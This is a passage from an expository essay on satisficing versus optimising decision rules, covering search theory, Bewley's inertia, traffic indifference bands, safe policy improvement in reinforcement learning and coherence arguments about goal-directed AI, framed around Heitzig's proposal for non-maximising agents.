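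The economist Martin Weitzman extended the theory in 1979 to options that differ in cost and prospects. Suppose one website offers a 20% chance of saving $100, another offers an 80% chance of saving $30, and checking either costs $5. The traveller should check the first website first, even though the second has the higher expected gain ($19 against $15), because she can stop if she finds the $100 saving. She gains $30.20 on average in that order, compared with $29.20 in the other. Weitzman's rule gives each option its own reservation value, which is $75 for the first website and $23.75 for the second. She checks the options from the highest reservation value down and stops once she has found a saving larger than all the reservation values that remain.

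Optimal rules often have the same form as satisficing rules. Artinger and colleagues give the example of the *secretary problem*, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and wants the very best one. Her chance of success is highest if she rejects the first 37%, then takes the next candidate who is better than all of them. After the first 37%, she acts like a satisficer whose aspiration level is the best of the rejected candidates. Mathematicians derived the 37% figure by maximising her chance of choosing the best candidate.

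How a person sets a threshold also determines what she has to know. The first traveller needs to know the range of fares, their probabilities and the value of her time. Simon pointed out that a house seller who wants the best acceptance price needs almost complete information about the offers she might receive in every later period. He proposed that she instead start with a high price, watch what people offer and adjust the price until somebody meets it, without calculating any probabilities.

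### Optimising how long to optimise

Finding the best time to stop itself takes time. A thorough optimiser would have to work out how long to spend finding it, then how long to spend working that out, and so on. Wall reports that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that Stigler's stopping rule may therefore demand more time, knowledge and computation than models of people with unlimited abilities. The philosophers David Schmidtz and Alex Michalos concluded from such regresses that a true optimum cannot be reached.

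*We Are Optimizers*, a philosophical paper that defends optimising, replies that satisficing leads to the same regress. A satisfactory option has to come from a satisfactory set of options, and somebody has to choose that set too. A diner with a French menu could look up what bouillabaisse is, or consider other restaurants, before deciding what is good enough. In practice people end the regress by not deliberating. They take the menu as given, just as they choose shoes for a party from the ones they already own.

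This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks satisficing needs no starting point. But the satisficer has less to justify, because she doesn't claim she stopped at the best moment. The optimiser in *We Are Optimizers* doesn't claim this either. She only needs to pick the best of the options she has found good enough to consider. Satisficing still differs from optimising on this account, because the commuter who compares only E and D and switches to D is optimising, while the commuter who takes the first acceptable route without comparing it with the others is not.

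The paper also makes a less convincing argument. Suppose a seller can wait for an endless series of offers, each 20% above the last. The paper argues that because no offer is the best, all are equally good and stopping at any of them is optimal. But the tenth offer is more than five times the first. Since every offer has a better one after it, none is optimal, and a seller who accepts the tenth is settling for something good enough.

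Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, two AI researchers, dealt with the regress differently in the 1990s. They called an agent *bounded optimal* if its program does at least as well, on average, as any other program that could run on the same machine in the same environment. The agent doesn't need to work out how long to think, because its designer has to find the program. The best program for a slow machine might well take the first acceptable option, so an agent can be bounded optimal without optimising in Heitzig's sense. But the designer still has to search for the best program, and may have to settle for a good one.

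### What people do

In 2011 the economists Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin published an experiment to show how people search as well as what they choose. Participants had to add up positive and negative numbers to find the value of each option, so an option made up of 7, −3 and 6 was worth 10. They could earn money by choosing well, and they indicated which option they preferred at each moment, so the experimenters could follow each search from its first choice to its last.

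Participants moved from lower-valued options to higher-valued ones, which is consistent with examining one option at a time and keeping the best so far. They stopped when they found an option above some level. Artinger and colleagues report that a satisficing model described this behaviour best. But a stopping level alone doesn't show that someone is satisficing, because the traveller with a reservation value has one too. Other experiments in the review found that people who can learn from experience come close to the optimal stopping rule. Participants also generally choose the best of the options they have examined, though they miss better ones they never looked at.

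Artinger and colleagues argue that whether satisficing is sensible depends on what the person can know. Under *risk*, she knows all the options, everything that might happen and how probable it is, as the traveller with evenly spread fares does. She can calculate the best rule, and satisficing usually does worse. For example, if the $340 allowance had been $400, the second traveller would have spent an average of $358, counting her time, $18 more than necessary.

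Under *uncertainty*, nobody can list everything that might happen. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found modern decision theory, gave the example of planning a picnic, to which he did not think his theory applied. Other problems are well defined but *intractable*, because no person or machine can search all the possibilities. Chess, for example, has about 10¹²⁰ possible games. In both cases an optimum may exist, but nobody can calculate it, so researchers have to compare rules by their results. Artinger and colleagues report that simple rules often do surprisingly well and sometimes beat very complex ones.

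Their example of uncertainty comes from Artinger and Gigerenzer's earlier study of used-car dealers. Nearly all the dealers started with a high price, held it for a fixed time and then lowered it, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. A dealer may therefore ask less for one of two almost identical cars because it has been on the lot longer. A standard economic model fitted the average price and the spread of prices but did not predict how individual prices changed over time. Dealers in densely populated areas with many competitors waited less before cutting the price, presumably because they found out sooner that a car wouldn't sell. This suggests that the dealers adapted their rule to local conditions, though it doesn't prove that no other rule would have earned them more.

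### How a satisficer can become an optimiser

A satisficer becomes an optimiser if her standard is strict enough. The commuter's fastest routes are A at 30 minutes and B at 34. With a limit of 32 minutes, only A is acceptable, so she will keep looking until she finds the fastest route.

Minami, Kono and Takahashi (2021), in *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing*, use this in machine learning. They study *bandit problems*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. For the basic version of the problem, they define the optimal aspiration level as halfway between the average rewards of the best and second-best options. An agent with that level explores until it finds the best option, which takes few trials, and then stays with it.

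It is hard to know where to set the level. Someone who knows that the best route takes 30 minutes and the next best takes 34 has already done most of an optimiser's work, even if she doesn't yet know which routes they are. Without knowing those times, she has to guess. No route will satisfy her if she guesses 28 minutes, and she may stop at B if she guesses 35.

Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, prove a more general connection. They define loss as the amount by which an option's average reward falls below a threshold, so options above the threshold have no loss. If the threshold equals the best average reward, this is the standard loss that optimising algorithms try to keep low. For lower thresholds, they show that each of their satisficing problems is equivalent to a known maximising problem, which lets them reuse existing algorithms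 and performance limits. The satisficer may still not end up with the best option. With a 40-minute limit, the commuter has no loss on A, B or C, so an algorithm that minimises her loss may leave her on C forever.

#### Raising one's standards

A satisficer can also reach the optimum without knowing anything about it beforehand, if she adjusts her standard in the right way. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, study someone who makes the same choice again and again and relies only on what happened before. For the commuter, let H be the travel time she aspires to. If she has taken a route K times and it took m minutes on average, its score is

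K · (H − m).

A route she has never tried scores zero. Each day she takes the route with the highest score, so she abandons familiar routes for a new one only when all of them have disappointed her. She then moves H towards m\*, the best average time she has found so far:

new H = α · (old H) + (1 − α) · m\*,

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this kind of adjustment *realistic*.

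Realism alone can leave her on a bad route. Suppose α is one half, she aspires to 50 minutes and she happens to try E first. E takes 45 minutes, so it pleases her. Her aspired time falls to 47.5 minutes, then to 46.25, and keeps approaching 45 without reaching it. E always takes slightly less time than she aspires to, so she never tries another route.

She does better if she starts out ambitious. If she aspires to 10 minutes, every route disappoints her at first. But if she tries E, D and B in that order, her aspired time relaxes to just over 34 minutes, so B satisfies her and she stays on it. If she had aspired to zero minutes, the same three trips would have left her aspired time just under 33, so B would have disappointed her and she would have gone on to find A.

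How ambitious she has to be depends on the routes, which she doesn't know in advance, so it is safer to become ambitious again from time to time. Suppose that on certain days she sets H two minutes below the best average so far. If she is taking B, her target is then 32 minutes. B doesn't meet it, so she tries the remaining routes and finds A. These ambitious days must never stop, but they must become rarer, so that she spends almost all her time on the best route she has found.

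Gilboa and Schmeidler prove this for a finite number of options with random results that have a finite average and variance and are independent from one occasion to the next. If the person starts with high enough ambitions, the proportion of occasions on which she chooses an option with the highest average tends to 100%, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. If she has repeated bursts of ambition, this happens with probability 1, however ambitious she is at the start. They conclude that renewing one's ambition matters more than starting with high ambitions.

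They compare the bursts of ambition to the random moves in simulated annealing, a search method used in chip design. Each day the commuter asks only which route has disappointed her least, without calculating which is best or planning ahead. Yet in the long run she behaves like a maximiser of expected utility. The result requires the same problem to recur many times, so it doesn't apply to someone who sells one house. But a designer who wants an agent not to end up at the optimum has to limit how its aspiration level may rise, as well as telling it to satisfice.

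### The 499-dollar flight

The commenter on Heitzig's post complained that a satisficer with a $500 limit might buy a $499 flight when an equally good one cost $400. Simon had anticipated this objection in 1955, when he wrote that one might say a rational seller would prefer $25,000 for a house to $16,000, even if both prices were satisfactory.

Simon gave two answers to this objection. Offers may come one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 before she knows whether anyone will offer $25,000. The extra money may also matter so little to her that dividing prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory approximates what she wants well enough. Neither answer helps if she has both offers at once and would like the extra $9,000, but in Simon's appendix, a seller who receives several acceptable offers on the same day accepts the highest. A flight program built on this model would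 stop searching once it found an acceptable fare, and if it had found two, it would buy the cheaper one.

The objection therefore applies to a more radical kind of satisficer, who knows she could have a better option without giving anything up and still takes one that is merely good enough. Some philosophers, most famously Michael Slote, have defended such choices. Slote's examples are someone who turns down a snack that would do her good and a homeowner who accepts less than the highest offer.

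#### Giving up the best for a reason

Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, argues that most of these defences concern *motivated submaximisation* rather than satisficing. He considers *transparent* situations, in which a person knows exactly what her options are and how they rank, so ignorance can't explain why she takes a lesser one. In motivated submaximisation, she takes it because of a *countervailing consideration*, a separate reason that conflicts with getting as much of the good as she can. A *satisficer*, in Tucker's sense, has no such reason. She aims at a good-enough amount purely for its own sake and takes the lesser option because it achieves that aim.

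Tucker discusses four widely accepted reasons for knowingly taking less than the best:

- There may be no best option. If a genie offers someone any level of well-being, however high, she has to name a level below some other that she could have had.
- She may have a special tie to someone. A parent may choose what is best for the family over what would do slightly more good for everyone.
- The options may be good in ways that she can't measure on one scale, so whichever she takes will be second best in some respect.
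- The best option may violate somebody's rights.

A person in any of these positions can still want as much of the good as possible. A customer who would like to save $99 might still pay $499 for a flight because the airline selling the $400 ticket treats its crews badly. Her reason doesn't support buying the more expensive ticket when the two flights are otherwise the same. Tucker finds no existing argument that supports satisficing in his sense, but he also thinks the three main objections to it fail. He describes the result as a kind of stalemate.

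The most common of those objections has two premises. The first is that if an option is better than a good-enough alternative, a person has some reason to choose it. The second is that a person who has a reason to choose one option over another needs a countervailing consideration to justify choosing the second option instead. Together they imply that satisficing is inappropriate in a transparent situation. The customer has a reason to take the $400 ticket, since it saves her $99, and nothing counts against it. According to Tucker, even Slote may accept both premises, since he allows that people have a standing reason to choose the best.

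Philip Pettit made a similar criticism of Slote in 1984. He argued that someone who knowingly takes the worse option has no reason for passing over the better one, because any reason for the worse option is a stronger reason for the better one. Michael Byron, another critic, accepts a good-enough choice if it helps the person get the best of something else. A traveller might stop comparing fares to spend the afternoon with her children. Ben Bradley criticises moral theories that count an act as right if its results are good enough, arguing that they permit people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Under a similar rule, a program that already held the $400 ticket could cancel it, buy the $499 one and still complete its task.

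#### A sale with nothing to lose

*We Are Optimizers* describes a case with almost the same structure as the two flights. Moe is selling a house and has five offers, each 20% higher than the one before. All the buyers will keep their word, he loses nothing by waiting, and he cares only about the price. Could he rationally accept the fourth offer instead of the fifth?

The paper admits that simply calling the higher price a better reason would assume what it needs to prove. It argues instead that Moe would contradict himself. To explain why he rejected the third offer, he has to say that the fourth is 20% higher. But the fifth is also 20% higher than the fourth.

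Moe could avoid the contradiction by saying that he needs a certain sum and has no use for more. If the fourth offer is the first to reach that sum, he can consistently reject the third and be indifferent between the fourth and the fifth. But then he doesn't regard the fifth offer as better for him. The same reasoning applies to the customer with two tickets. If she has a use for the $99, she has a reason to take the cheaper flight. If her employer pays for any ticket under $500 and she doesn't care about its money, neither flight is better for her, so she loses nothing by buying the more expensive one.

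Slote answers that a person may rationally be content with enough even if she can't justify her contentment to people who don't share her outlook. For example, someone who believes in moderation may be satisfied with modest wealth. *We Are Optimizers* objects that this would make any choice rational as long as the person finds it reasonable. A man who was going blind from overwork could justify continuing to work on the grounds that only the greatest possible wealth would satisfy him.

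Patricia Greenspan offered a different case. She was on holiday on the Italian Riviera and could have gone on to Rome, where she would have been happier, but she was content to stay. *We Are Optimizers* replies with invented numbers. Suppose she has seven days left, a day in Rome is worth 12 units of happiness, a day on the Riviera is worth 10, and the journey takes one day and reduces her happiness by 2 units because of the trouble involved. Rome then gives 6 × 12 − 2 = 70 units, the same as seven days on the Riviera, so she gives up nothing by staying.

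This shows only that her behaviour could be optimal, because with one unit less trouble Rome would have been the better option, by 71 to 70. Her case also differs from the two flights, because going to Rome takes trouble.

The paper goes too far in arguing that a person who can't tell which option is best can't satisfice either. It claims that calling one option good enough and the others not good enough already makes that option the best. The paper's own example of a highway engineer choosing a road surface shows otherwise. Each surface has a score out of 1 on three measures, and the weights show how much each measure counts.

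| Surface | Drainage (weight 0.2) | Ease of paving (weight 0.1) | Durability (weight 0.7) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Hot-rolled asphalt | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Porous asphalt | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Concrete has the highest score under the table's weights. But suppose the engineer doesn't know what weights to use and instead requires at least 0.6 on every measure. Then only hot-rolled asphalt is acceptable. So people can satisfice on several measures without ranking the options overall, which is the use Simon had in mind for separate aspiration levels.

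#### Which cases survive

A customer can reasonably end up on the $499 flight if the program stopped before it found the cheaper one, because more searching takes time and effort. She can also reasonably keep a $499 ticket if changing it would cost more than $99, or prefer it because the cheaper flight is worse in a way she cares about. But in the commenter's case, the program knows both fares, either ticket takes one click to buy, and the flights are equally good, so the customer loses $99 for nothing. The philosophers' stalemate doesn't justify the program's choice, because the customer isn't content with $499, even if an agent rationally could be.

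The program could avoid this loss with very little extra computation. It would still stop at the first acceptable fare, but buy the cheapest acceptable ticket it had already seen. This adds no searching, but it returns the optimum of a small set, so Heitzig's first law would forbid it unless he exempted comparisons among options already found.

He would have some reason not to exempt them. The commenter stipulated that the flights were equally good, but a program can check only whether they meet the customer's listed requirements. As with Heitzig's propeller plane, the cheapest flight may be cheap because of a danger that nobody listed. A program that buys the first of ten acceptable flights, in random order, has only a one-in-ten chance of choosing it. The $99 would then be spent on reducing that risk. In Tucker's terms, the designer is a motivated submaximiser, who wants to save the customer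 money but gives up some of the savings for safety, even if the program's only goal is a fare under $500.

Whether the precaution is worth the money depends on how likely the list is to be incomplete and how bad the omission could be. For scheduled flights, which regulators already hold to a safety standard, $99 is probably too much to pay. Accepting such a loss is easier to justify when an agent can choose among plans that nobody has checked.

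## Rules that ask only for an improvement on the present course

A program that buys a randomly chosen acceptable flight gives up some money to guard against dangers nobody has listed. Another precaution is to stay with an option that people have already tried and leave it only for a better one. This decision rule requires only an improvement, with no aspiration level and no search for the best option. Economists, traffic engineers and computer scientists have each studied versions of this rule, which differ in how clear an improvement has to be before anyone acts on it.

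### Best options and unbeaten ones

Travel time ranks all six routes, but the commuter may care about more than time. Suppose A takes 30 minutes on a motorway and B takes 34 minutes along a quiet river. She can't say how many minutes the river is worth, so she finds neither route better than the other, but she doesn't find them equally good either.

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) distinguishes optimal options from maximal ones. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other available option, and *maximal* if no available option is better. If A and B are the only routes and neither is at least as good as the other, both are maximal but neither is optimal. The two ideas coincide when a single objective function, such as travel time in minutes, ranks the options, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

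Sen points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. A commuter who has not ranked two routes cannot identify an optimal one, but can take either if a maximal route is enough, since neither has been judged worse than the other.

A person can be unable to rank two options without finding them equal. Suppose a new junction cuts B to 33 minutes. The new B is better than the old one, so if A and the old B had been equally good, the new B would be better than A. But the commuter may find A and the new B just as hard to compare. *Optimization and Maximization*, David Emmanuel Gray's teaching slides on Sen's theory, gives the example of someone who can't rank saving a life against winning a cash prize, and still can't when the prize gets bigger.

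When neither of two roads is better than the other, a commuter following an improvement rule stays on the one they usually take. Two commuters with exactly the same preferences can therefore keep taking different roads.

### Bewley's status quo rule

Truman Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986) applies this idea to uncertain results. In the standard theory, a person has one probability distribution and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Bewley's decision-maker doesn't know the true probabilities, so she has a set of distributions. She prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. Under Bewley's *inertia assumption*, she leaves the status quo only for an option she prefers to it.

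Suppose the commuter's usual route, E, always takes 45 minutes. She learns of two new roads, a bridge and a bypass, both of which are slower when there is a jam. She thinks the chance of a jam could be 20% or 50%, and has no view on which is more likely.

| Road | Clear | Jammed | Average if jams have a 20% chance | Average if jams have a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
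| Bridge | 35 | 60 | 40 | 47.5 |
| Bypass | 38 | 50 | 40.4 | 44 |

The bridge would save her five minutes on average under one distribution and add two and a half under the other, so she doesn't take it. The bypass is faster than E under both, so she switches to it. Adding the probabilities between 20% and 50% wouldn't change either decision, because the averages would lie between those in the table.

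Her final choice depends on where she starts. If she usually took the bridge, she would keep taking it, because E and the bypass are both slower when jams have a 20% chance. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule instead ranks every option by its worst average, which puts the bypass first at 44 minutes, whichever road she usually takes.

Bewley claims only that inertia is consistent with rationality, not that rationality requires it. He values it partly because it explains ordinary behaviour. On the standard theory, two people who assign different probabilities to an event should be willing to bet on it, yet people often disagree and seldom bet. Under Bewley's theory, they bet only if the lowest probability one of them considers possible is above the highest the other considers possible.

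However, Bewley's rule requires more than an improvement, because he also assumes that the decision-maker never picks an option if another available one is better under every distribution. If the commuter knows the times of all six original routes for certain and cares only about time, A beats every other route, so she has to take A, whereas a bare improvement rule would let her stop at D. Bewley's decision-maker differs from an optimiser only when uncertainty leaves her unable to rank some options.

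She can also miss a gain that requires two changes at once. In one of Bewley's examples, a man will earn 3 units next period if things go badly and 5 if they go well. He thinks the chance of a bad outcome lies between one sixth and one third, and he borrows 2 units to spend now. Later, an insurer unexpectedly offers him 2 units in the bad case for every unit he gives up in the good one. A little insurance would help him if the chance is one third but harm him if it is one sixth, so he declines.

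He would have done better under every probability in his range if he had borrowed slightly more at the start and planned to buy insurance if anyone offered it. Neither change is a clear improvement by itself, just as the commuter on C finds no single swap that brings her closer to A's 30 minutes. Bewley concludes that the man should have considered the possibility of insurance, however unlikely, but that nobody can plan for every option that might turn up. Faster computers wouldn't help, he adds, because the limit is people's imagination.

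### Drivers who ignore small savings

Many drivers wouldn't change their route to save a few seconds, but traffic engineers usually assume that they would. In the standard model, drivers keep switching until nobody can save any time, so every route in use between two places takes equally long. Mahmassani and Chang (1987), in *On Boundedly Rational User Equilibrium in Transportation Systems*, replaced this equilibrium with a state in which all drivers are satisfied with their present choices. Each driver switches only if the time saved is larger than a threshold, called the *indifference band*.

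Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads. If x drivers take the first road, the trip takes 10 + x/100 minutes. If y drivers take the second, it takes 15 + y/100 minutes. The times are equal when 750 drivers use the first road and 250 use the second, and everyone then drives for 17.5 minutes. With a band of 2 minutes, any split that puts between 650 and 850 drivers on the first road is stable.

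| Drivers on the first road | First road | Second road | Total for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 16.5 minutes | 18.5 minutes | 17,200 minutes |
| 750 | 17.5 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 17,500 minutes |
| 850 | 18.5 minutes | 16.5 minutes | 18,200 minutes |

Drivers who ignore small savings can be better off as a group. With 650 on the first road, they spend 300 minutes less in total than they would if each took the fastest road available. This is because every extra car slows the others on its road, and a driver who switches to save time doesn't count that delay. But the band can also leave them worse off, as in the 850 split, and the rule doesn't favour either outcome.

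The split drivers reach depends on where they start. Suppose 750 drivers use the first road, and then it closes for a year. When it reopens, the first driver to return would take about 10 minutes on it, compared with 25 on the second road. Drivers return until the first road is only 2 minutes faster, which happens when 650 have switched. The other 100 stay on the second road, even though the roads themselves have not changed.

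In a similar case in Minneapolis, the bridge that replaced the collapsed I-35W bridge carried less traffic than the old one, even though it would have saved many travellers a substantial amount of time, according to *Indifference bands for boundedly rational route switching* (2017). The usual assumption that people always take the shortest route can't explain this. The article estimates a model in which drivers switch routes only if the saving exceeds a threshold, called an indifference band. It assumes that the bands are lognormally distributed, with most people having fairly small bands and a few having very large ones.

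Bands are only one possible explanation. Some drivers may have changed jobs or moved house while the bridge was closed, and others may not have known how much time it would save them. Han, Szeto and Friesz (2014), in *Formulation, existence, and computation of boundedly rational dynamic user equilibrium*, explain that researchers find the width of the band by studying drivers, for example through surveys, or by fitting a model to observed traffic. A fitted band may reflect ignorance and habit as well as indifference to small savings.

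Traffic researchers also describe the band in a way that looks much less like an improvement rule. In *Boundedly rational user equilibria (BRUE)*, travellers may take any route whose travel time is within the band of the *shortest* route's time, which is an approximate optimum with a tolerance of 2 minutes. The documentation of tabench, a software package for traffic models, states the same condition and notes that a band of zero gives the standard equilibrium.

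The two descriptions agree only if drivers compare their present route with every other one. The commuter on E has a band of five minutes, so she switches only to save more than that. If she considers only single swaps, she stays on E, because switching to D would save her only four minutes. If she considers all six routes, she keeps switching until she is on A or B, because from any other route A would save her more than five minutes. So a driver who follows this rule and knows all the roads ends up close to the optimum, but one who knows only the nearby roads may not.

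### Replacing a policy only when the data support it

In *reinforcement learning*, a program uses rewards to learn a *policy*, a rule for which action to take in each situation. Programs often learn by trial and error, which can be dangerous or slow in fields such as medicine and farming. In *safe policy improvement*, the program instead learns a new policy from records of how an existing one, the baseline, has performed. The new policy should replace the baseline only if it is very unlikely to be much worse.

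Let ρ(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns, with later rewards counting for less. If π_b is the baseline and π is the new policy, the guarantee is

Pr( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the new policy falls short of the baseline by more than the allowance ζ. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that this allowance means the new policy need not be an improvement at all. A program that always kept the baseline would satisfy the guarantee. So the guarantee excludes policies that are too far below the baseline, but the designer needs another rule to choose among the rest.

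#### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes the best-known method, *baseline bootstrapping*. The program counts how often the records contain each action in each situation. If an action's count is below a threshold, the new policy takes it exactly as often as the baseline did. The program gives all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

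Suppose a route program has records of 1,000 trips through a junction. The baseline turned left on 600 of them, went straight on 390 and turned right on 10, in line with its fixed probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. With a threshold of 20, the new policy still turns right 1% of the time, even if all ten right turns were very quick, since that could easily have been luck. The other 99% of the time, it turns left or goes straight, whichever looks faster.

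Laroche and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid, where a program has to get from one corner to the opposite one. A move goes in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4, and the best possible policy scores 0.6. They generated records, trained new policies on them and scored the results, repeating the whole process 100,000 times.

Ordinary learning, which adopts whatever policy looks best in the data, beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced disastrous policies, sometimes even with a great deal of data. The baseline had taken some actions only once or twice, and ordinary learning favoured those whose results happened to look good, which is another example of the optimiser's curse. In the worst 1% of runs, one version of baseline bootstrapping still scored above the baseline on average. That version has no proof of safety, and the version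 with a proof did slightly worse.

How much the method helps depends on the baseline. In randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, almost anything was an improvement, and ordinary learning did better on average than the bootstrapping methods and was no less safe. With a very good baseline, only the bootstrapping methods avoided serious losses in their worst runs. In a simulated helicopter task, ordinary learning with a neural network did worse than the baseline on average, while bootstrapping did better.

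The proofs require far more data than the experiments used. By Laroche and colleagues' formula, a program on the small grid needs about eight million records of every action in every square to trust all its data and lose no more than 0.1 with 95% confidence. In the experiments, a threshold of 20 was enough to make the method safe. The support for the method therefore comes mostly from tests, and the theory explains only a little of its success.

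#### Later versions

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced the sharp threshold with a gradual limit, so that the policy may change more where the data are better. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) covered cases where people made the decisions and nobody knows their exact policy. The program estimates the baseline from the records, with little loss of performance.

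More recent work tries to use less data. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool records from different situations when the designer knows that they share a probability, such as the chance of slipping on ice. On some benchmarks, this reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100. But in some runs the new policy did worse than the baseline, because one wrong estimate affected many situations at once. These losses were all within the allowance ζ, but the allowance was so large that it ruled out very little. On a taxi benchmark, for example, it was about 2,895 points.

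A policy that copies the baseline may also copy its dangerous behaviour, such as sometimes driving into a wall. Galesloot and colleagues therefore add a *shield*, which removes actions that make it too hard to reach the goal without passing through a dangerous state. To choose which actions to remove, the program estimates a range for each probability from the data and assumes the worst values in that range. The designer has to list the dangerous states and know which moves are possible. On four benchmarks, the shield usually improved both average and worst-case results, especially when data were scarce.

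A stricter test drops the allowance. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), a program uses one part of the data to propose a policy that abstains in doubtful cases, where the baseline decides instead. It uses the other part to calculate a lower limit for the policy's gain over the baseline, and adopts the policy only if that limit is above zero. In more than 2,000 runs on artificial data, it adopted a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

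In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) extend the idea to programs that keep learning while they act. They prove that a policy improves steadily if each update stays close enough to the current policy. On 57 Atari games, their program matched or beat strong standard methods.

#### Maximising among the safe policies

Despite its name, safe policy improvement usually involves optimisation. Baseline bootstrapping picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that copy the baseline wherever data are scarce. If the data cover every action well, this constraint no longer applies, and the method returns the policy with the highest estimated reward overall. Laroche and colleagues show that this policy is then very likely to be within ζ of the true optimum.

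Heitzig's first law would forbid this, but the guarantee doesn't require it. A program could adopt the first policy it finds that passes the test, though it would usually earn less reward. Whether it would also be safer depends on the source of the danger. Bootstrapping already restricts actions that have rarely been tried, but if the reward leaves something out, a policy can pass every test and still be harmful, because the test compares only rewards.

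### Many small changes

An agent may apply an improvement rule hundreds of times, with each new option becoming the baseline for the next decision. Changes that look harmless one at a time can then add up.

Critics of incomplete preferences often warn of a *money pump*, in which someone pays a little for each of a series of swaps and ends up where they started, only poorer. Bewley's rule prevents this as long as the decision-maker's set of distributions stays the same. She accepts a surprise offer only if it raises her expected value under every distribution in the set, so each swap improves her position and she can never return to an option she has left.

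A slightly looser rule doesn't give this protection. Suppose the commuter accepts any route that isn't worse than her present one. She starts on the river road when it takes 33 minutes. She can't rank it against the motorway, so she accepts the motorway. She can't rank the motorway against the old 34-minute version of the river road either, so she accepts that too. After two changes she is back on the river road, and her trip takes a minute longer.

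The allowance ζ builds this looseness into safe policy improvement. If the baseline scores 0.4 and ζ is 0.02, ten replacements in a row could reduce the score to 0.2 without breaking the guarantee once. The combined confidence also falls with each replacement. If δ = 0.05 for each one, the upper bound on the probability of at least one failure reaches 1 after 20 replacements, so the combined guarantee ensures nothing, although the actual risk may be much lower.

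*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) works out this second effect for a method that should keep a policy within q safety limits after every update. Over H updates, the probability that the policy stays within all of them is at least 1 − 2qHδ. With one limit and δ = 0.001, this lower bound is 80% after 100 updates and zero after 500. A designer can choose a smaller δ, but the program then needs more trial runs for each update.

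Risk can also accumulate within a single policy. The shield that Galesloot and colleagues propose counts only the danger from the present state onwards, not the risks the program has already taken. Suppose it allows any action that leaves at least a 90% chance of reaching the goal safely. A program could then take five actions in a row that each carry a 10% risk, with only a 59% chance of surviving all five.

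A designer can limit the losses from ζ by testing every new policy against the original baseline as well as the current one. The total loss after ten replacements could then reach only 0.02, instead of 0.2, provided every test gives a correct result. But someone has to keep collecting data on how the original policy would perform now.

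## Whether every decision maximises something

An agent that only improves or satisfices can stop short of the best available option, but a commenter on Heitzig's forum post doubted that it would differ from a maximiser. Robert Miles's AI safety videos had convinced the commenter that the idea of an agent that optimises nothing is incoherent, and that the useful question is which function an agent maximises. If that is right, Heitzig's first law forbids every decision, and satisficing is a way of maximising something else.

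The simplest argument for this view applies to any program at all. A more serious one applies only to agents with consistent preferences.

### A function that any program maximises

Let P be a program that takes an input x and returns a single output, P(x). Now define

f(x, y) = 1 if y = P(x), and f(x, y) = 0 otherwise.

For any program P, we can define a function f so that P always returns an output with the highest score on f. Suppose a bad route planner returns route E on weekdays and route F at weekends. If f gives 1 to E on weekdays, 1 to F at weekends and 0 to everything else, the planner maximises f. A program that tosses a coin maximises a function that gives heads and tails the same score.

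Heitzig raised this construction himself and called it a mathematical triviality. Nobody can write down f without first knowing what P does, so f can't be used to predict what P does. The commenter's modified function for capped scores had a milder form of this defect.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the same fact against a common argument that advanced AI will pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) summarises his reasoning: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make an agent goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. It maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever it does in each situation.

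In Grace's reconstruction, Shah further argues that not all behaviour endangers humanity, so a concept that fits all behaviour can't show that an agent is dangerous. This also helps Heitzig, who can grant that every agent maximises something in the trivial sense, since his ban does not apply to that sense.

### Losing trades and consistent preferences

The more serious argument is that an agent with cyclic preferences is open to a money pump. Suppose an airline passenger prefers a window seat to a middle seat, an aisle seat to a window seat, and a middle seat to an aisle seat, and will pay a dollar each time she moves to a seat she prefers. If she starts in the middle, she will pay three dollars in total to move to the window, then to the aisle, and then back to the middle.

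John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s what consistency requires when results are uncertain. A *lottery* gives each possible outcome a probability, and L ≽ M means that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M. Their theorem is usually stated with four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
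- *Continuity*: if L ≽ M ≽ N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- *Independence*: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

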